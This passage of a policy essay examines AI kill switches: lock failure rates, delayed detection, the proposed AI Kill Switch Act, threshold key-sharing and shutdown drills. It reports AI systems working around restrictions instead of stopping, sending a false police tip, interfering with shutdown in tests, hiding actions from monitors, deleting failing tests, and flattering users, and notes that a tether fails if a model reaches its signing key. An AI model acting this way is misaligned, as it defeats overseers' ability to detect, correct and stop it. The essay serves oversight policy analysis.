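| None | $500.00 | 1,000,000 |
| 99% | $64.40 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | $60.44 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999% | $60.00 | 1 |

A lock that holds 99% of the time already removes almost all the value to thieves that a lock can remove. Improving it further would barely help theft victims, so Apple was sensible to turn to parts instead. But if the locked devices are AI systems and the aim is containment, what matters is the number that get free, shown in the last column. A lock that holds 99.9% of the time would be an outstanding result against theft, but it would still leave 1,000 systems free.

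Whether it is acceptable to leave 1,000 systems in a million free depends on the harm. If the danger is that robots with a known fault knock people over, and the free robots are much like the rest, stopping the other 999,000 prevents about 99.9% of the injuries. The remaining 1,000 matter much more if one free system is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of being used that way, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is used that way is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the chance of having even one free system among the million below 1%, each lock could fail no more than about once in 100 million, which is 100,000 times less often than the lock that works so well on phones.

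The assumption that locks fail independently is also optimistic. Locks of the same design tend to fail together, because whoever defeats one can often tell everybody else how. A maker might see no failures for three years and then lose control of 100,000 machines in a month. For a million machines, an average reliability of 99.9% can mean that 1,000 get free gradually, or that there is a one in 1,000 chance of losing control of them all, and past success doesn't show which.

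The 1,000 are also unlikely to be a random sample. Thieves take phones from whoever is careless, but an AI system gets free because its holder worked to free it. The people most determined to misuse a system are among the most likely to pay for its release. They can buy several machines, ruin most of them in the attempt, and still free one.

A single failed lock can do more damage with AI systems than with phones or harvesters. Unlocking one harvester frees only that machine. But if someone with an unlocked robot can also extract its model in usable form and publish it, the model becomes as hard to contain or shut down as any open-weight release, even if the locks on the other 999,999 robots never fail.

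## Who decides to use the switch, and on what evidence

A lock that no owner can remove has no effect until someone decides to use it. Premise 5 requires that someone notices trouble in time, has the authority to act, and uses it properly. Better hardware helps little with any of this. Even a provider with complete control over its model can fail because nobody is monitoring it.

### Two months to find a false tip

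In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic described the wider problem that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

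The company had the weights and faced no hostile owner, so it could have stopped the model at any moment in July, but it didn't know there was anything to stop. Two months is about 300 times as long as Anthropic took to withdraw Fable 5 in June, so a faster switch would have made almost no difference in Philadelphia.

A lease wouldn't have helped much either. In principle, the centre reconsiders each machine at every renewal, but a centre with thousands of machines has to renew automatically unless something looks wrong. Attestation would have correctly confirmed that the approved model was running.

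Closer monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider's agents carry out a million tasks a day and ten of them go dangerously wrong. A monitor catches nine of the ten, but also flags one harmless task in every thousand. Staff then get about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. No company would withdraw a popular model because of one such alarm. It could reasonably pause the task that set off the alarm and have a person look at it, since pausing one task does little harm if the alarm is false.

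Outsiders may have the evidence before the provider does. The Philadelphia police had the tip the day Claude sent it, but presumably couldn't tell that an AI had written it. If agents identified themselves and their provider in everything they sent, recipients would at least know which company to contact.

Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests. A tether enforced outside the model is useful because it doesn't need the model's cooperation. A model can ignore an instruction to end its own process, but it can't keep running on servers its provider has switched off or renew its lease without the signing key. This advantage disappears if the model can reach the key or change the software that enforces the lease. The tether also doesn't help against a model that hides what it is doing, because the centre then has no reason to act.

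### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Noticing trouble does little good if the government has no clear power to respond. In June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, order a shutdown.

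The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in the text Lieu published, applies to AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. A lawyer who spoke to TechTarget called the revenue threshold very high and expected few companies to reach it.

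Read literally, the revenue test would also exempt new models. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so Fable 5 would have been exempt on the day the government wanted it withdrawn. The department could perhaps fix this by counting a company's successive models as one technology, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The department would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring this, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to do it, so companies might have to build the switch before the standards were published.

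### What would count as an incident

The department could order a company to act only after determining that a *covered incident* had occurred. Any of these would qualify if it happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
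- the system hides a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or can shut it down;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

The final category could include fairly minor faults. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The bill requires a response proportionate to the incident, which should rule out shutting down a whole model over one deleted test. However, it lets the department set the standard of proof.

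In other respects the definition is narrow. Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face intrusion and the danger from Anthropic's models, yet it might not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A test is arguably no longer structured once an agent has entered another company's production systems, but the bill doesn't settle the question. In June the government acted on the Amazon researchers' report, which was evidence of what might happen, whereas the bill allows an emergency order only after something has happened.

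Under the bill, companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. That deadline wouldn't have shortened the two months in Philadelphia, because the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic found the tip. If Claude sent the tip during a structured test, Anthropic wouldn't have had to report it. Hiding from a monitor also counts as an incident, but a company won't report hiding that it never detects.

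### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the department would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that received an order would have to carry it out, tell affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for example by audit or inspection, and report to Congress.

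The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and *telemetry*, the records that a running system sends back. Investigators could then study what went wrong, and the company could restore the model if the order proved to be a mistake. But a dangerous model would still exist after shutdown, and containing it would depend on how well the company guarded the weights.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Leaving the order in force makes sense if the system is doing harm, because a company could otherwise keep it running for months by litigating. If the order is wrong, the company would lose at least several days of business,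 and Lieu's text doesn't provide for compensation.

Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would ruin it. For a company earning $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, the same fine would equal a fifth of daily revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which a large company would probably fear more. DW objects that the scheme would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, which is true, though the same could be said of most safety laws.

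A more worrying clause exempts violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a bug could escape any penalty by repairing the switch a few weeks later.

### Developers who only publish weights

The bill as introduced targets companies that host models. A developer that publishes its weights and runs no service probably doesn't offer the model through a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and may earn nothing from the downloads. A cloud company that rents out the same model could be covered if it earned enough from the rentals. The department could order that company to stop, but people running their own copies would be unaffected. A robot sold with its model on board might fall outside the bill for similar reasons.

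Rep. Ted Lieu's argument for urgency is based on what hosted models do. In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he pointed to "advanced closed-weight models" that were already hacking other companies without authorisation. The bill tells the department to consider how developers make their weights available when it updates the definitions, so the department could try to cover developers who publish their weights. But those developers can't recall downloaded copies, so the department could usefully impose requirements only before publication, such as a safety review, and the bill contains no such requirement.

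### Proposals that had not become law by December 2026

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whose party had just elected him to its fourth-ranking post in the House, wanted it passed before the session ended in January. If it didn't pass by then, someone would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu was also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

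Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed leaving the switch with the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require one in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the government would not activate it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on 16 September. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and suggested a committee to study the risks. Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay. Senators in both parties had expected no progress. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

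Paul's objection has some force against a broad mandate but much less against Lieu's bill, whose thresholds exclude nearly all medical software. A hospital could still use a product built on a covered model, and a shutdown order would affect that product too.

A California bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On 18 September 2026, he revived the idea in an executive order that gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to require a kill switch, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order also asked how to widen incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". It did not itself require a shutoff, according to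 CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

One idea under consideration in California deals more directly than Lieu's bill with how incidents get noticed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) mentions placing independent third parties inside AI companies to verify their safety frameworks and assess their evaluations. These third parties might spot an incident that the company had missed or preferred not to find. Newsom released wide-ranging recommendations on 18 November, and LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) focused on the switch, but recommendations alone don't oblige any company to build one.

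The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, could limit what California does next. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month. The original wording seems to threaten California's plans for reporting and inspection more than it threatens a requirement for a switch.

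Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The title is part of a quotation about superintelligences "created in the US". Britain could shut down servers on its own territory and perhaps block access to foreign ones, but it couldn't stop an American company's model from running in Virginia. That limit is a good reason to seek agreements with the countries where the servers are, but a weaker reason to have no switch for servers in Britain.

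### Choosing where to intervene

An official with full authority still has to choose what to switch off. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divide the possible interventions into levels, from physical hardware up to software and communications. Each level has an *intervention owner*, the organisation with technical control, which may not be the company that built the model. At each level the owner can usually intervene narrowly or broadly.

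| Level | Likely owner | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | AI provider | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Network | Network operator | Block one address | Cut connections among many addresses |
| Physical infrastructure | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the provider can close that account without affecting other users. If an agent has escaped without its provider's knowledge, organisations that have never worked together may need to take several broad actions at once. CSET recommends that officials look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident and decide how they will verify that it worked.

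In the first hour, responders may not have the information they need to find the least disruptive measure. They might know that an attack is coming from one data centre but not from which of its 20,000 chips. They can either disconnect the building, which interrupts every other customer, or keep investigating while the attack continues. Good records let responders take narrow action much sooner.

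Lieu's bill applies to providers, not to network operators or data-centre owners as such. If an agent moved to a rented server in another company's data centre, its original provider could no longer stop it, and the department would need some other legal power over the data centre's owner.

### A power that others could use

The people who hold the switch may themselves be a threat. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued against kill switches in chips in the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He compared it to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption design from the 1990s that included a backdoor for the government. Researchers found security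 flaws in it.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and a remote switch under American control would make its products much harder to sell abroad. Reber's argument also does not distinguish a secret backdoor from a published licensing scheme, although publishing the scheme would not remove the single point of failure. He accepted remote tools that customers choose and control, such as those for finding or wiping a lost phone, but these don't help when the centre needs to stop the customer.

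Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, faced the same problem as a buyer. In 2025 it tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL in an isolated underground site. Yutong had remote access to its bus's systems, including the one that controls the battery and power supply, for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus couldn't receive updates remotely. Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and nobody could steer the bus remotely.

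Ruter responded with plans for stricter purchasing rules, firewalls, and a delay on incoming signals so that it could examine updates before they reached a bus. For Oslo, these are sensible precautions against a foreign company. They would also weaken a tether, because a customer that can hold back an update could probably hold back a stop command too. A country that wants to stop its own robots abroad will face firewalls that other countries have bought for the same reason as Ruter.

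Individuals as well as governments can break into a shutdown system. *Hacker Disables More Than 100 Cars Remotely* (2010), by Kevin Poulsen for Wired, describes how a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's account to disable more than 100 cars belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. The dealership had sold the cars on credit and fitted them with a device that could prevent them from starting if the buyer missed payments. The dealership changed its staff passwords, and police arrested the former employee. The device couldn't stop a car that was already moving, which probably prevented much worse harm.

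One stolen password was enough to affect the whole customer list. With AI systems, the equivalent might be the key that signs a fleet's stop commands. A thief with that key could halt every robot that accepts commands signed with it, which could endanger lives if they all stopped in traffic, as a hundred driverless taxis did in Wuhan. If the fleet relies on leases, an attacker can stop it without stealing anything, by destroying the signing key or keeping the centre offline until the leases expire.

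### Sharing the key

The usual way to avoid a single point of failure is to divide control among several holders. With a *threshold signature*, *n* people or organisations each hold a share of a key, and any *k* of them can produce a valid signature, but fewer than *k* cannot. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a stop command needs three of the five holders to agree. Petrie proposes splitting the key for his chip licences for similar reasons.

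Suppose that thieves have a 5% chance of obtaining any one share, and that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, the choice of *k* has a large effect:

| Shares needed for a stop command | Chance that thieves can stop the fleet | Chance that the holders can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
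| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The 3-of-5 rule is better than a single key at both preventing theft and keeping the switch usable in an emergency. Requiring all five keys almost eliminates the risk of theft but makes the switch unusable in two out of five emergencies. These figures are invented, and they assume that the keys fail independently, which may not hold. Five holders in one country may all receive the same government order, and five copies of the same key-storage device may share a flaw.

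The effect reverses for leases, because the machines need signatures to keep running. Under a 5-of-5 rule, any one holder could stop the fleet by refusing to sign. More generally, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough. A low *k* therefore protects users from an unjustified stop, while a high *k* makes it harder to keep a dangerous fleet running. The designers have to decide which mistake worries them more, and they may well want different rules for renewing leases and sending commands.

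Limiting what an order can do also reduces the damage from a stolen or misused key. Lieu's bill directs the department to consider a graduated framework, in which a company might slow a model, disable one capability, or move users to a backup or an earlier version before shutting anything down. A fleet operator could similarly cap how many machines one signature can stop. If the cap were 500 every ten minutes, a thief would need more than three hours to stop 10,000 robots, giving staff time to cancel the key. The operator would face the same delay in a real emergency, so it would need a way to lift the cap, perhaps by having more key holders sign the order.

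Courts are slow, but they are the main protection against an official who uses the switch for the wrong reasons. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon grew out of contract terms, which suggests how easily a government might come to see an uncooperative company as dangerous. Under Lieu's bill, judges would review an order only after it took effect. The prospect of review might still deter a poorly justified order, particularly since the department would also have to explain itself to Congress. The bill would protect companies better if any order expired unless a judge approved it within a day or two, and this need not delay the first shutdown.

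### Drills

A switch that nobody uses can break without anybody knowing. CSET compares AI kill switches to the emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, where engineers have long dealt with this problem. If hidden faults appear at a rate of *λ* a year and staff test the system every *T* years, it will be broken for about *λT*/2 of the time on average, as long as that fraction is small. With one hidden fault every ten years, a yearly test leaves the switch broken about 5% of the time. A monthly test reduces this to about 0.4%.

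A useful drill would test the people as well as the machinery. It would begin with an ambiguous report, perhaps late on a Friday, and check whether the right person answers the phone, enough key holders are awake, and the staff can tell which machines to stop. The operator could then actually stop a small part of the fleet. That would also show what users depend on, though the interruption would annoy some of them.

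Lieu's text doesn't mention drills. It requires companies to maintain the technical capability to shut down, which the department might interpret to include testing. Without a testing requirement, companies would have little incentive to look for faults before an emergency, because they would have 30 days to correct any defects.

### When users want the system back

Even with a tested switch and clear authority, the people at the centre may not want to use it, because users can object strongly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they missed its warmth. Within days OpenAI had brought it back for paying customers.

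GPT-4o had not caused an emergency, and a company facing one might have held firm. But the model wasn't entirely harmless. OpenAI had withdrawn an update that April because it made the model excessively flattering, and in November several families and users sued, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. *Can't we just unplug it?* had predicted that emotional attachment would make AI systems hard to turn off, and GPT-4o is about as clear an example as one could expect from a product people knew was a chatbot.

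The more a shutdown costs, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that a shutdown would prevent and *C* the cost of the shutdown, then shutting down is worthwhile when *p* exceeds *C*/*H*. If the shutdown would cost $50 million and the harm would be $1 billion, the threshold is 5%. A company that would bear the whole cost of the shutdown but only $100 million of the harm would want to be 50% sure. If users come to depend on the system and the cost rises to $200 million, the threshold for the public rises to 20%, while the company would lose money by shutting down even if it were certain of the danger.

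This is the best argument for not leaving the switch entirely with companies, as Kennedy's bill would. Fines and liability can narrow the gap by making the company bear more of the harm. Officials also have distorted incentives. They lose no revenue in a shutdown, so they may act on too little evidence, but those who expect blame for a hospital's broken software may wait too long. Frazier finds it unclear what a kill switch would shut off. That uncertainty makes either mistake more likely, because nobody can estimate *C* without knowing what will stop.

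OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It had announced the date two weeks earlier in *Retiring GPT-4o* (2026), and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. By then it had spent six months adapting newer models to include what people had liked about the old one. Some users still objected, but this time the company didn't reverse its decision. A centre that has to stop a dangerous system immediately can't prepare its users this way unless it started long before anything went wrong.
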